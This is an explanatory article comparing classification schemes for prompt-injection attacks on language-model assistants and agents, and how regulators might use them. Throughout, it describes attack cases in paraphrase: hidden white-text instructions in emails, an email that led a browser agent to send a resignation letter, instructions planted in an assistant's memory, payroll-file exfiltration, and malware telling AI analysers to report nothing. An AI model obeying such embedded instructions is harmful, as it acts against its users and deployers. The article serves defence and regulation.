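# Shared classifications of prompt-injection risk and their use in regulation

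## What prompt injection is and why regulators need common terms for it

Prompt injection is an attack in which text given to a language model overrides the instructions of the model's operator or user. A language model is the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and it produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Companies now build these models into email programs, web browsers, recruitment tools and programming software. In these products, much of the text the model receives comes from people the operator and user have no reason to trust.

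Security researchers coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 and have not agreed since on how to classify the attacks. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) count more than a dozen taxonomies, which are classifications with stated categories and rules for assigning cases to them. Some divide attacks by the route the text takes, others by the stage of the attack or the harm it does. The survey also covers more than twenty public collections of attack examples, none of which uses a standard set of categories. This lack of agreement is a bigger problem for regulators than for researchers. A regulator that wants to require protection against prompt injection and a company that must show it has complied may have different attacks in mind.

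### How an application assembles the model's input

Take a firm that gives its staff an email assistant. The assistant can open the user's inbox, search the firm's documents, draft and send messages, and keep notes from one session to the next. When an employee asks for a summary of unread mail, the language model inside the assistant receives far more than that request. The surrounding software builds one long text out of several parts:

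- The *system prompt*: standing instructions, in ordinary language, that the builder or operator wrote in advance. They might confine the assistant to work matters.
- The *user message*: here, the request for a summary.
- *Retrieved documents*: passages that the software looks up because they seem relevant, such as a list of current projects.
- *Tool results*: a tool is a function that the model can ask the software to run, such as opening the inbox. The software runs it and pastes the output, in this case the full text of the emails, into the input.
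- *Memory*: notes from earlier sessions, such as the employee's preference for short summaries.

The model then produces text. If that text is a request for another tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result and calls the model again. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "agent" for a system that works through a task in this loop.

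Damianakis and Psounis write the whole input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user message and d is everything else. The model should follow s and u and treat d only as content. In an injection, an attacker puts text into u or part of d so that the response breaks a rule in s or departs from what the user wanted. Because a model can answer the same input differently on different runs, an injection succeeds with some probability, and one failed attempt is weak evidence that it won't work.

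Builders mark where each of these parts begins and ends, but the markers enter the model as more text in the same sequence, and nothing inside the model enforces the boundaries. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the problem in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. He compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a field on a web page and the database runs it. Programmers learned to prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the typed value to the database separately so that it can never run as a command. A language model has no such separate input, since it only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far.

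Developers try to train their models to distinguish instructions from data. Their published policies rank the developer's own hard rules first, then the operator's instructions, then the user's, and give no authority to retrieved documents and tool results. This training makes a model less likely to act on a stray command in an email, but does not rule it out. Damianakis and Psounis cite controlled measurements in which widely used models did not reliably keep instructions and data apart.

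### Direct and indirect injection

*Direct prompt injection* comes from the person using the system. Suppose the system prompt restricts the email assistant to work matters, and an employee types a message claiming that the firm has lifted this restriction and asking for a limerick about the office printer. If the assistant writes the limerick, the user's text has overridden the operator's instruction, though it has done little harm.

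In *indirect prompt injection*, a third party places the text in material that the system reads. For example, a supplier with no access to the firm's AI assistant sends the firm a newsletter. In one line of white text on a white background, the supplier instructs any AI assistant that processes the message to end its summary with praise for the supplier's biscuits. The employee, who hasn't seen the line, asks for a summary of unread mail and gets one that ends by recommending the biscuits.

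The same route can also deliver more harmful instructions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) demonstrates an attack on the company's own browser agent, which was found by an automated attacker that OpenAI built. An email in the user's inbox contained instructions to send a resignation letter. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the letter to the user's chief executive and never wrote the reply.

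In a direct attack, the user is the attacker and the rules the model breaks are usually the operator's, whereas in an indirect attack the user is normally the victim. A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model produce output that it was trained to refuse for safety reasons. Jailbreaks overlap with prompt injection, and existing classifications differ on the boundary between the two.

The same message can be an attack in one context and a legitimate instruction in another. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing a sentence that asks the reader to send the completed report to an address below. If the user has asked for a summary, the assistant should report the sentence rather than act on it. If the user has asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions, the sentence is a legitimate command. The sender also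 matters, since a request for details of a share offering may be routine from a colleague and an attack from a stranger. Labelling a case therefore requires knowing the authorised task, meaning what the user asked the system to do and the system's policy permits.

### Why the advice is to contain the problem

David C thinks it is quite possible that no one will ever fully prevent prompt injection the way programmers can prevent SQL injection. He prefers to call the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. He advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to abandon any use of a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

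OpenAI reached much the same view in the same month, writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and comparing it with scams aimed at people. Fortune (2025) reported that statement alongside a warning from Brave, a rival browser company, that all AI-powered browsers are vulnerable to such attacks. Damianakis and Psounis describe "not solvable, only containable" as the broadly shared view of the field. This is a judgement about models as developers now build them, not a proof about every possible design. OpenAI's statement deserves some weight because it admits a weakness in a product the company sells, although it also lowers what customers can expect of that product.

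A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10^250 different fifty-token texts, so no tester can try them all. A filter that blocks known phrases cannot catch every attack either, because an attacker can always reword the request.

Containment therefore relies on ordinary software that limits what the model can do once an attack has worked. David C endorses the principle that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The email assistant could not send messages or open confidential files while it was reading mail from outside the firm. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* quotes the leaders of the Top 10 project at the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, giving similar advice. They tell builders to expect that attackers will fool the model and to make sure that "nothing important breaks" when they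 do.

The harm a prompt injection can do depends on which tools the model can use. An assistant that can only write summaries can, at worst, write a bad or misleading one. If it can also send mail, an attacker could use the newsletter's hidden line to request the payroll file. To estimate the worst case, David C suggests imagining that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. OpenAI likewise warns that a successful attack on a browser agent could do anything the user can do, including sending money and deleting files.

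Six cyber security agencies from five countries describe a hypothetical scenario in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises one minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's privileges, and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action took place under the agent's trusted identity. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

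Damianakis and Psounis also list real cases, including a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, known as EchoLeak, that let an attacker extract data without the user clicking on anything, and another in GitHub Copilot that let an attacker run code. They cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found injections at more than 12,000, or roughly one in 100,000. Any single page is unlikely to contain an injection, but an agent that browses all day opens many pages and is more likely to encounter one.

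### Who the provider and the deployer are

A *provider* is the organisation that develops a model or AI system and supplies it to others. A *deployer* is the organisation that puts the system to use in its own work or services. The email assistant may well have two providers, one that trained the model and one that built the assistant around it. The firm whose staff use it is the deployer. A typical division of control looks like this:

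| Part of the system | Who controls it | In the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training | Provider of the model | How often the model acts on commands inside an email |
| Built-in system prompt, tools and memory functions | Provider of the assistant | Whether a "send" function exists, and what the assistant can store |
| Local instructions, connected data and permissions | Deployer | Which mailboxes the assistant can open, and whether it needs approval to send |
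| User message | User | The request for a summary |
| Emails, attachments and web pages | Whoever writes them | The supplier's newsletter |

The boundary between the provider's part and the deployer's varies by product. In the vendor documents that Damianakis and Psounis summarise, "developer" and "operator" instructions have the same authority, so the documents do not show where that boundary lies. A firm that buys access to a model and writes its own assistant takes on the second row of the table as well as the third. The firm in the example can affect the first row only by choosing another model. The model's provider cannot know which mailboxes the firm has connected.

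### Four kinds of classification

People use "taxonomy" loosely for several kinds of document with different purposes. In the strict sense, a taxonomy lets two people assign the same case to the same category. It divides cases along one or more axes, each of which is a single property. Vassilev and colleagues offer one for attacks on machine learning in general. Their taxonomy gives indirect prompt injection the identifier NISTAML.015 and files it under three attacker aims: disrupting a service, corrupting its output, and obtaining private information.

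A *ranked risk list* sets priorities. The best known is OWASP's Top 10 for applications built on language models. According to SC Media, the August 2026 edition ranks prompt injection first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency (roughly, giving a system more power to act than its job requires). The ranking reflects practitioners' concern more than the number of incidents, since recorded cases are relatively few, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The entries also overlap. If a stranger's email causes an assistant to forward the payroll file, and the assistant never needed a "send" function, all three apply. This overlap is harmless in a list meant to direct attention, but it would distort statistics.

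A *weakness catalogue* records the flaws that make attacks possible. The Common Weakness Enumeration is a public example, and David C links to its entry for the confused deputy. Many attacks can exploit one weakness, so a reader can't tell from the name of a weakness which attacks a tester tried. A *glossary* defines terms without classifying anything. One publication can contain more than one of these, and the NIST report has both a taxonomy and a glossary.

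### Four kinds of regulatory instrument

The documents that might use such a classification differ in legal force. A *statute* is a law passed by a legislature. A *binding rule* is made by a regulator or ministry under powers granted by statute, and breaking it can bring a penalty. *Guidance* is advice from a public body on what to do or on how it interprets the law. A *technical standard* sets out detailed requirements agreed by a standards organisation. Following a standard is voluntary unless a statute, a binding rule or a contract requires it. The European standards body ETSI has published one on baseline cyber security for AI systems, TS 104 223, and David C aligns his advice with it.

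NIST calls some of its publications "guidance," which can mislead readers about their legal status. The report by Vassilev and colleagues carries a notice that the word does not have its legal or regulatory meaning there and that the document does not have the force of law. Its categories would bind a deployer only if someone with the authority wrote them into a rule or contract.

### Three readings of one requirement

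Suppose a binding rule requires the firm to "protect against prompt injection". The regulator, the firm and a tester it hires could each understand the rule differently, in good faith, and all miss the same attack. The regulator may mean that no outsider should be able to obtain personal data through the email assistant by any route. The firm may take the rule to mean installing a filter on incoming mail, which it has done. The tester may send the assistant several thousand attack emails and report the attack success rate, which is the share that achieved the attacker's goal.

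A general claim that a system resists prompt injection can conceal a gap in its defences, as Chang and colleagues show with a case modelled on a real attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The system in their case successfully restricts what text from untrusted sources can cause. An attacker then uses a document to plant a rule in the assistant's long-term memory, to take effect in a later session. In that session, the rule enters the input from memory, where the system may treat it as trusted guidance. The restriction still works as intended, but nobody designed it to govern what the assistant stores. A low attack success rate on a large test can also conceal the gap because, as Chang and colleagues point out, thousands of test cases may vary only a handful of properties.

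Definitions can also keep an attack out of incident records. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga criticises an incident guide that NIST and two other US agencies published in October 2026. On his reading, the guide treats an action caused by prompt injection as an instructed action, which falls outside its definition of a control incident. His company sells security services, so he has an interest in wider definitions. The guide is also mainly for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, and the narrower definition may make sense for them. But a firm that copied it into its own reporting procedure would have nowhere to record an incident in which prompt injection made its email assistant send the payroll file to a stranger.

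## Choosing what a common classification records

Anyone designing a common classification has to decide what counts as prompt injection before dividing it into categories. They also have to decide whether labellers look only at the injected text or also at the user's request and the system that received the text. Three designs published in 2026 make these choices differently.

### Whether jailbreaks count

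OWASP has moved this boundary between editions of its Top 10. An earlier version of *LLM01*, the prompt-injection entry, used "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* defines it as one form of prompt injection, in which the attacker's input makes the model disregard its safety protocols entirely.

Simon Willison (2024), the software developer who popularised the name "prompt injection", objects to people using it to mean jailbreaking. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his test, under which an attack is prompt injection only if an application joins untrusted text to its developer's trusted prompt. Jailbreaking targets the model's own safety filters. Sander Schulhoff (2024) writes in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* that he thought jailbreaking was a subset of prompt injection until an online discussion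 changed his mind.

Damianakis and Psounis take a similar view to Willison. They define a jailbreak by its target, the model's safety training, and prompt injection by its method, overriding an instruction from the operator or user. The two categories overlap, but neither contains the other. Getting a shop's support chatbot to recommend a competitor is prompt injection, though no safety training has failed. Coaxing forbidden content out of a model that has no system prompt is a jailbreak but not prompt injection, because there is no operator instruction to override.

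The boundary between prompt injection and jailbreaking matters to a regulator because different organisations can fix the two problems. OWASP advises developers that safeguards in system prompts and input handling can help against prompt injection, whereas preventing jailbreaks requires continual updates to the model's training. Only the model's provider can make those updates. Counting every jailbreak will therefore add failures to a deployer's records that it can fix only by changing models, but counting none will leave out incidents such as a public chatbot giving a customer instructions for making a weapon.

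A classification can avoid this choice by treating the defeat of safety training as a property of a case. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) has a field for this with two values. *Alignment bypass* means the attack defeats the model's training to refuse, and *capability abuse* means it misuses permissions the system already has. A case can have either value, both or neither. A regulator could count a case as prompt injection whenever the text overrides the operator's or user's instructions, and record separately whether it also got past the safety training. The regulator could use that record to decide when to take the matter up with the provider.

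### Leaks of the system prompt and accidents

The earlier OWASP entry included revealing the system prompt in its definition of direct prompt injection, and Damianakis and Psounis also count extracting a confidential one. SC Media lists "hidden context exposure" as a separate category in OWASP's 2026 edition. Both headings can apply to one event, since exposure can be the result of a prompt injection. A model may also quote its system prompt in reply to an innocent question. It is therefore better to record a leak as an effect. If "leak" and "prompt injection" were alternatives in one list, a firm could lower its apparent number of injections by recording some of them as leaks.

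OWASP's 2025 entry also counts unintentional direct injections, in which a user's input accidentally makes the model behave unexpectedly. Damianakis and Psounis count only text that an attacker wrote. Suppose a supplier's invoice asks the reader to forward it to the accounts department, and the firm's email assistant forwards it along with a confidential thread. The supplier meant no harm, but the assistant has disclosed information that a thief might have wanted, and the limit on its permissions that would stop a theft would also have prevented this disclosure.

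Counting accidents as attacks would inflate the figures for hostile activity, but leaving them out would require a deployer to guess what a stranger intended before deciding whether to record an incident. A sensible compromise is to record accidents but exclude them from statistics on attacks, and to allow "none" and "unknown" as entries for the attacker's goal.

### One sentence under three requests

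The unit of a classification is what a labeller must examine before assigning a label. Damianakis and Psounis use a *span*, the shortest stretch of injected text that changes one thing the model takes into account. Chang and colleagues use the injected instruction together with the authorised task and the system. McHugh uses the text and how it enters and leaves the system, but his record has no field for the user's request.

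The earlier example, a document with a sentence asking the reader to send the completed report to the address below, shows the difference. In every row of the table except the last, the address belongs to an outsider who wrote the sentence hoping to get the report. In the last row, it belongs to a colleague. The labels follow Chang and colleagues' definitions.

| The user's request | Is the sentence an attack? | Relation to the user's topic | What the attacker wants to change | The user's task |
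|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise this document | Yes | Off-topic | The assistant's actions, by adding a message | Preserved |
| Email the completed report to my supervisor | Yes, if the outsider wants the address to replace the supervisor's | On-topic | Only the recipient of a message the user asked for | Disrupted |
| Carry out the instructions in this document | No | None | Nothing | Not affected |

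Damianakis and Psounis's scheme labels the sentence a plain command in every row. McHugh's record would also show the same objective each time, sending the report. A reader can't tell from either label whether the sentence was an attack.

Damianakis and Psounis don't expect their labels to determine whether a text is an attack. Their definition of prompt injection refers to the system prompt and the user's message, so someone has to make that decision before the labelling starts. They also take their examples from public collections of attacks, where the decision is already made. A text-only scheme can sort known attacks well enough, but it doesn't help a regulator when a deployer claims that an employee had told the assistant to follow the document.

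Anyone can apply text-only labels without information about a particular system. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 8,663 attack texts from many collections this way. Chang and colleagues, whose labels record whether the source is trusted, had to mark that status as unknown for two well-known test collections because the collections' creators had not specified it. These trust labels can also change when a deployer changes its policy. For example, an email from a coworker counts as a trusted source only if the firm's system treats internal mail as trusted.

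Chang and colleagues treat the system as a black box and use only properties that are documented or that an outsider can observe, such as the available tools, the policies in force and what the system keeps in memory. A deployer should already have most of this information on file.

### Choosing the axes

Five axes cover most of what people want to record. *Delivery* is how the injected text reaches the model. *Construction* is how the text's wording and form make the model comply. The *attacker's goal* is the intended result, such as obtaining a copy of the payroll file. *Persistence* is whether the attack leaves something behind that can influence later sessions. *Effect* is what the system actually did.

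If one list mixes these axes, its categories overlap, as the entries in OWASP's Top 10 do. Damianakis and Psounis found that, of 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes, 779 described construction at least in part. Most of the schemes were organised around an axis other than construction or mixed several axes.

A classification axis can also be clear without helping a deployer choose a defence. *A Security Risk Taxonomy for Prompt-Based Interaction With Large Language Models* (Derner, Batistič and colleagues, 2024), written partly for policymakers, sorts attacks by who or what they harm (the user, the model or a third party) and by what is lost (confidentiality, integrity or availability). These categories are useful for describing harm, but integrity attacks on users include one in which someone intercepts a lawyer's question on its way to the model and changes it to ask for fictional cases.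 Encrypting the connection would help against that attack but not against an instruction hidden in a newsletter.

An attack's goal and its effect also need separate entries, because the same attack can succeed on one attempt and fail on another. Chang and colleagues label what the attacker designed the text to do and separately report what happened. If they labelled only outcomes, an attack meant to leave the user's task intact would look like an attempt to disrupt it whenever a weak model failed to finish the task.

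### PIAtlas and its six construction classes

To build their taxonomy, PIAtlas, Damianakis and Psounis first held the attacker's request fixed, for example that an email assistant send the meeting notes to an outside address, and considered what else in the text the attacker could change to make the model comply. They describe the model as making six decisions: it reads the text, attributes it to a source, ranks it against its other instructions, weighs the reasons for complying, judges the request within a situation, and chooses a form of response. Each decision depends on a different part of the injected text, and the taxonomy has one class for each part.

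| Class | What the attacker changes | Typical form | Defence aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Cancels earlier instructions or adds a step to the user's task | Training the model to rank instructions; detecting departures from the task |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Imitates the format of a system message or tool result | Marking or separating data from instructions |
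| Obfuscation | How legible the text is to inspection | Encodes, misspells, translates or splits the instruction | Decoding and normalising text before checking it |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Claims authority, urgency or consent | Verifying authority outside the prompt |
| Scenario framing | The situation | Gives the model a new role or a fictional world | Training the model to behave consistently across roles |
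| Output coercion | The form of the response | Dictates an opening or forbids a refusal | Checking the model's output |

An attack usually contains several spans and can belong to several classes. Labellers first decode any hidden text, then test for structural spoofing, output coercion, scenario framing and social engineering, and leave instruction manipulation until last. Damianakis and Psounis give rules for close cases. A false claim to be a manager is social engineering if it appears in ordinary prose and structural spoofing if the attacker imitates a system tag to make it. Telling the model to play a manager is scenario framing. The six classes are divided into 34 techniques and 131 more specific forms.

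Some evidence suggests that apparent source deserves its own class. Willison describes an experiment in which researchers reworded attacks to look less like text typical of a particular role, while keeping their meaning for a human reader. Average attack success in their dataset fell from 61% to 10%. The example he quotes is a request for help making a drug, so it is more direct evidence about jailbreaks than about instructions hidden in emails.

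The choice of six classes is less well supported. Damianakis and Psounis call the number a heuristic and accept that someone could reasonably merge social engineering with scenario framing. Their six decisions simplify how models behave and do not correspond to known parts inside a model. None of the 1,488 earlier categories required a seventh class, which supports the number, but the people who matched those categories to the classes had also designed the classes.

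A bigger difficulty for a regulator is that PIAtlas deliberately leaves out delivery, the attacker's goal and the method used to find the attack. When Damianakis and Psounis applied its classes to thirteen publicly disclosed incidents, instruction manipulation appeared in all thirteen and no incident needed more than three classes. They report that in many of these incidents the trick that mattered was in the delivery. Construction labels help a provider train a model to resist each kind of persuasion, but are less useful to a deployer choosing which mailboxes to connect.

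### Nine dimensions of indirect prompt injection

Chang and colleagues cover only indirect prompt injection and treat the user's own messages as context. They give each attack one of two values on each of nine dimensions:

| Dimension | The two values | What it changes for a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | The system's policy treats the source as untrusted, or as trusted | Restrictions on untrusted text will not stop an attack from a trusted source |
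| Fragmentation | One input contains the whole attack, or several inputs each supply a part | A filter that checks inputs separately may pass parts that look harmless alone |
| Presentation visibility | The text is visible in a stated view of the material, or hidden from it | A human reviewer cannot object to text that the screen does not show |
| Instruction interpretability | A stated reviewer can understand the text directly, or must first decode, translate or reassemble it | The model may understand text that the reviewer or a detector cannot |
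| Conditionality | The instruction applies unconditionally, or only if a stated condition holds | A test that does not meet the condition will not trigger the attack |
| Agent state modification | The attacker seeks no lasting change to the agent, or wants to alter its memory, preferences, skills or configuration | Deleting the original message does not delete a stored rule, so the system needs controls on what it saves and reuses |
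| Topic relation | The attack is unrelated to the user's task, or changes information or actions within it | Limits on permitted actions can block some unrelated requests, but related ones are harder to tell from legitimate content |
| Intended effect | The attacker wants to change which actions the agent takes, or only their content | Checking the names and order of tools will not reveal a changed recipient or amount |
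| Original-task completion | The attacker wants the user's task to fail, or to succeed alongside the attack | A correct answer does not rule out an unauthorised action |

Some of the properties a classification might record are easy to confuse. A plain-English instruction in a web page's code comments is hidden from someone viewing the page, but readable once exposed. An encoded string in the middle of the page is visible but unreadable. Showing reviewers the page's code would solve only the first problem. Fragmentation refers to how many inputs the attacker supplies, so one email that makes the assistant take six steps is still a single payload.

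Labellers need different information for different dimensions. They can judge fragmentation and conditionality from the injected text alone. To judge interpretability, they also need a specification of the reviewer's languages and technical background. For topic relation, intended effect and task completion, they need to know the authorised task as well as the injected text. Source label, visibility and state modification depend on the system. For example, a labeller can rule out state modification if the assistant has no memory or other lasting state.

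The attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot mentioned earlier shows why conditionality and state modification are separate. The attacker placed an instruction in a document about Albert Einstein. Copilot produced the requested summary and asked whether it had been helpful. If the user answered yes or no, this met the attacker's condition, and Copilot stored a malicious instruction in memory. The condition determined when the attack started, and the memory allowed it to continue into later conversations.

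Chang and colleagues also tried changing several properties at once. They took 40 cases from AgentDojo, a public set of tests for AI agents. None of the 40 succeeded against a recent model. An AI system then rewrote the cases so that each attack was conditional, related to the user's topic and aimed only at content. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks succeeded (17.5%). This suggests that the properties matter in combination, but it cannot show which one made the difference. The rewriting could also change the user's task and the test for success, so Chang and colleagues present the figures as a descriptive comparison.

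None of the nine dimensions records the harm an attack causes. In one case, an instruction in a spreadsheet cell makes a model include other customers' data in its answer, in a form that the Mac's terminal program turns into a network request that sends the data off the machine. Because the model only produced altered text, the attack has the same "content-only" value as one that misreports the total on an invoice, though a privacy regulator would want to tell the two apart.

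### The component model

McHugh works at Preamble, a company that reported an early prompt injection to OpenAI in 2022. He compares an attack with other kinds of software exploit, which security analysts routinely describe part by part, and proposes seven components. Consider a version of the supplier's newsletter in which the hidden line tells the assistant to send the payroll file to an outside address:

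- The *carrier* is the harmless-looking material around the instruction, here the newsletter. It has to survive a human glance and be relevant enough for the system to read it.
- The *delivery vector* is direct or indirect, with a note of the channel. This attack is indirect and arrives by email.
- *Concealment* is whatever hides or disguises the instruction from people, filters or the model's own safety checks. The newsletter uses white text on a white background.
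- A *context-break* makes the model treat what follows as a new instruction, for example by falsely indicating that the previous task has ended. The newsletter has none.
- *Privilege escalation* takes the two values described above, alignment bypass and capability abuse. The assistant may already search documents and send mail, so this is capability abuse.
- The *payload* is the instruction that does the work, in this case to find the file and send it.
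- The *return channel* is how the results reach the attacker. Here it is the outgoing email.

McHugh records persistence separately from delivery. A malicious instruction in a programming assistant's configuration file may arrive indirectly on one day and take effect weeks later, so calling it a "persistent delivery" would confuse how it arrived with how long it lasted. He also allows the return channel to be empty, since an attacker may need nothing back. For example, Check Point Research found a malware sample containing an instruction for any AI system analysing it to report no malware. The attempt failed against the models Check Point tested.

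The payload has the most detailed entry. An analyst lists the attacker's objectives in order, with the tool the attacker wants to use and the intended result. Requests to "show current customer info" and to "pull the active account record" count as the same objective. This lets investigators connect attacks that have no words in common.

McHugh's six classes of payload are reconnaissance, data theft, actions such as payments, persistence and spreading, denial of service, and subverting a security system. The original newsletter doesn't fit well into any of them, because it only made the assistant praise biscuits, without stealing anything or calling a tool. A regulator concerned with misleading advice would need another class for altered answers.

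### Where the three designs differ

The three designs record some features of an attack in different places and others not at all:

| Feature | PIAtlas | Nine dimensions | Component model |
|---|---|---|---|
| White text on a white background | Not recorded (delivery) | Hidden presentation | Concealment |
| Encoded instruction | Obfuscation | Transformation required | Concealment |
| Imitation of a system message | Structural spoofing | Not recorded | Context-break |
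| False claim to be a manager | Social engineering | Not recorded | Privilege escalation |
| Rule saved in the assistant's memory | Not recorded | Agent state modification | Persistence |
| Data leaving through an image link in the answer | Not recorded | Only as altered content | Return channel |

The component model covers every feature in the table, but its parts can overlap. McHugh notes that a switch of language often counts as both concealment and a context-break. The model also omits the user's request, and without it a labeller may be unable to tell whether a case is an attack at all.

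The designs also have different rules for admitting a new category. Damianakis and Psounis require a new class to pass four tests:

1. It works through a mechanism that no existing class covers.
2. Nobody can express it as a technique within an existing class without changing that mechanism.
3. It recurs in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents.
4. A distinct kind of defence targets it.

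Chang and colleagues require that a new dimension capture a distinction the others cannot fully express, and that changing its value materially affect which defences work or what those defences need. McHugh gives rules for assigning text to his seven components but none for adding an eighth. He defends the seven by arguing that earlier frameworks each describe only part of an attack.

Damianakis and Psounis would classify the words of an instruction inside an image as usual and treat the image as the means of delivery, so the image would add no class. Chang and colleagues name the medium (text, image or audio) as a possible tenth dimension for agents that handle more than text. Recording the medium is more useful to a deployer with a text-only filter, which would miss the attack.

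Chang and colleagues' rule may also admit classes that they have not used it for. According to Damianakis and Psounis, each construction class has its own kind of defence. If they are right, structural spoofing and social engineering would seem to meet the rule's requirements, but Chang and colleagues' nine dimensions cannot express either.

Requiring each category to need a different defence is a good test for a regulator to borrow, because it excludes categories that would add paperwork without changing what anyone does. The requirement for three public sources is harder to adopt. It excludes speculative attacks, but firms often keep incidents confidential. A regulator that receives private reports could therefore know about a serious new attack long before three reports of it became public.

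### A minimum record

The record below is this reference's own synthesis, and none of the three designs proposes it. It takes the authorised task and system from Chang and colleagues, construction from Damianakis and Psounis, and the separate entry for persistence from McHugh. The example is again the newsletter containing a request for the payroll file, and the record assumes that the attack worked.

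| Field | Entry for the payroll attack | Case for leaving the field out |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised task | Summarise unread mail; policy forbids sending payroll data outside the firm | The user's request may contain personal or confidential information |
| System | Can read mail, search documents and send messages without approval; keeps notes between sessions; treats outside mail as untrusted | The entry needs updating whenever permissions change, and a leaked copy would help attackers |
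| Delivery | Email from outside the firm; web-style formatting; hidden from the reader | New products keep adding channels, so any fixed list will date |
| Construction | Instruction manipulation | Nearly every attack has this label, and a deployer cannot retrain the model |
| Attacker's goal | Obtain payroll data | It may be a guess, especially after a failed or accidental injection |
| Persistence | None | Many systems keep nothing between sessions |
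| Effect | Sent the file to an outside address and completed the summary; did not defeat safety training | The same test can give a different result on the next run |

Most of these objections can be met by filling in the field carefully rather than dropping it. A deployer can describe the authorised task in general terms without copying the user's words. It can keep the detailed list of permissions in its own files and give the regulator a summary. An "other" entry with a short description would cover new delivery channels until the list was revised. The goal can be recorded as "none" for an accident and "unknown" where the evidence is unclear.

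The entry for persistence should also distinguish "not possible", for a system with no lasting state, from "none found", which requires someone to have checked the memory. The entry for effect describes what happened in a single incident. For repeated tests, the tester would replace it with the attack success rate and the number of attempts.

The strongest objection is to recording an attack's construction, because a deployer can limit the damage from hidden instructions in email by restricting the assistant's permissions, without knowing whether the text used urgency or a fictional role. The field could be optional for deployers and compulsory for providers and specialist testers, who can use it to find weaknesses in a model. The authorised task should be the last field to be removed, since without it a regulator cannot tell whether the assistant was attacked or did what its user asked.

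## How the frameworks in public use differ

No framework in wide public use has all seven fields of that minimum record, because each publisher had a different purpose. NIST wanted a common language for researchers and standards writers. OWASP wanted to tell developers which risks to deal with first. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps one catalogue of attackers' techniques and another of software flaws. MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for its AI benchmarks, classifies jailbreaks. NIST, OWASP and MITRE each give the payroll attack in the supplier's newsletter a different label, and MLCommons gives it none.

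### NIST AI 100-2

NIST published the current edition of its taxonomy, AI 100-2, in March 2025. In it, Vassilev and colleagues cover attacks on all kinds of machine learning, from image classifiers to chatbots, and describe their terms as a starting point rather than a complete list.

They sort attacks on generative AI first by objective. The attacker may want to disrupt the service (availability), make it work against its purpose (integrity), obtain confidential information (privacy), or get output that the system's owner has restricted (misuse). They then sort by what the attacker can control:

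- *Query access* lets the attacker send messages to the system. Direct prompt injection needs only this.
- *Resource control* lets the attacker change a document or web page that the system will read, which makes indirect prompt injection possible.
- *Training data control* lets the attacker add or alter examples that a model learns from.
- *Model control* lets the attacker change the model itself, for example through a service for customising it.

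Classifying risks by control is more useful to a deployer than classifying them by intent, because the deployer can find out who can write to each mailbox and shared folder but can often only guess what a stranger wanted.

An index gives each type of attack an identifier, so people can refer to it exactly and find the matching defences. The payroll attack matches both NISTAML.015, indirect prompt injection, and NISTAML.039, "compromising connected resources". One example of the latter is an email assistant that forwards mail to an attacker's inbox. The number isn't a reliable guide to an attack's objective. NISTAML.015 starts with .01, the code for availability, but the index also lists it under integrity and privacy.

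NISTAML.018 is harder to use. The index lists it as "Prompt Injection", but it covers only attacks by the system's own user, which the main text calls direct prompting attacks. The text defines direct prompt injection as the subset of these in which the system adds the user's instructions to more trusted ones, such as a system prompt. Jailbreaks are also direct prompting attacks, so coaxing forbidden content out of a model with no system prompt would get the "Prompt Injection" identifier without meeting the text's definition of direct prompt injection.

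Most techniques also have no identifier of their own. Vassilev and colleagues describe role-play, orders not to refuse and several ways of encoding a request, all of which come under .018. Hiding an instruction in a part of a page that people don't see has no identifier. The text uses .016 for disrupting a service through indirect injection and .017 for doing so with a time-consuming task, but the index omits both.

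Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary. They would have no category for the supplier's invoice, which led the assistant to forward a confidential thread even though the supplier meant no harm.

### OWASP's two Top 10 lists

OWASP has published three editions of its Top 10 for applications built on language models. All three list prompt injection first, as LLM01, but its scope has grown. CrowdStrike's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications*, a security company's guide to the 2023 edition, describes the attack as crafted input that influences or overrides the model's intended behaviour, and the word "crafted" suggests an attacker.

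OWASP's 2025 entry on prompt injection doesn't require an attacker. In one of its scenarios, a company puts an instruction in a job description to help it identify applications written by AI, and an applicant who doesn't know about the instruction uses a language model to help with the application. OWASP calls this an unintentional injection, but only the applicant acted unintentionally, because the company wrote the text to influence a model. Anyone who marks cases as accidental or deliberate would need a rule about whose intention counts.

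The 2026 edition, dated 4 August, extends the entry again. According to the security company Invicti, the entry now covers attacks that cross between media such as text and images, instructions that persist in memory, and the wider damage an agent can do. Damianakis and Psounis describe the entry as organised by delivery (how the text arrives), propagation (how it spreads) and encoding (how the attacker disguises it).

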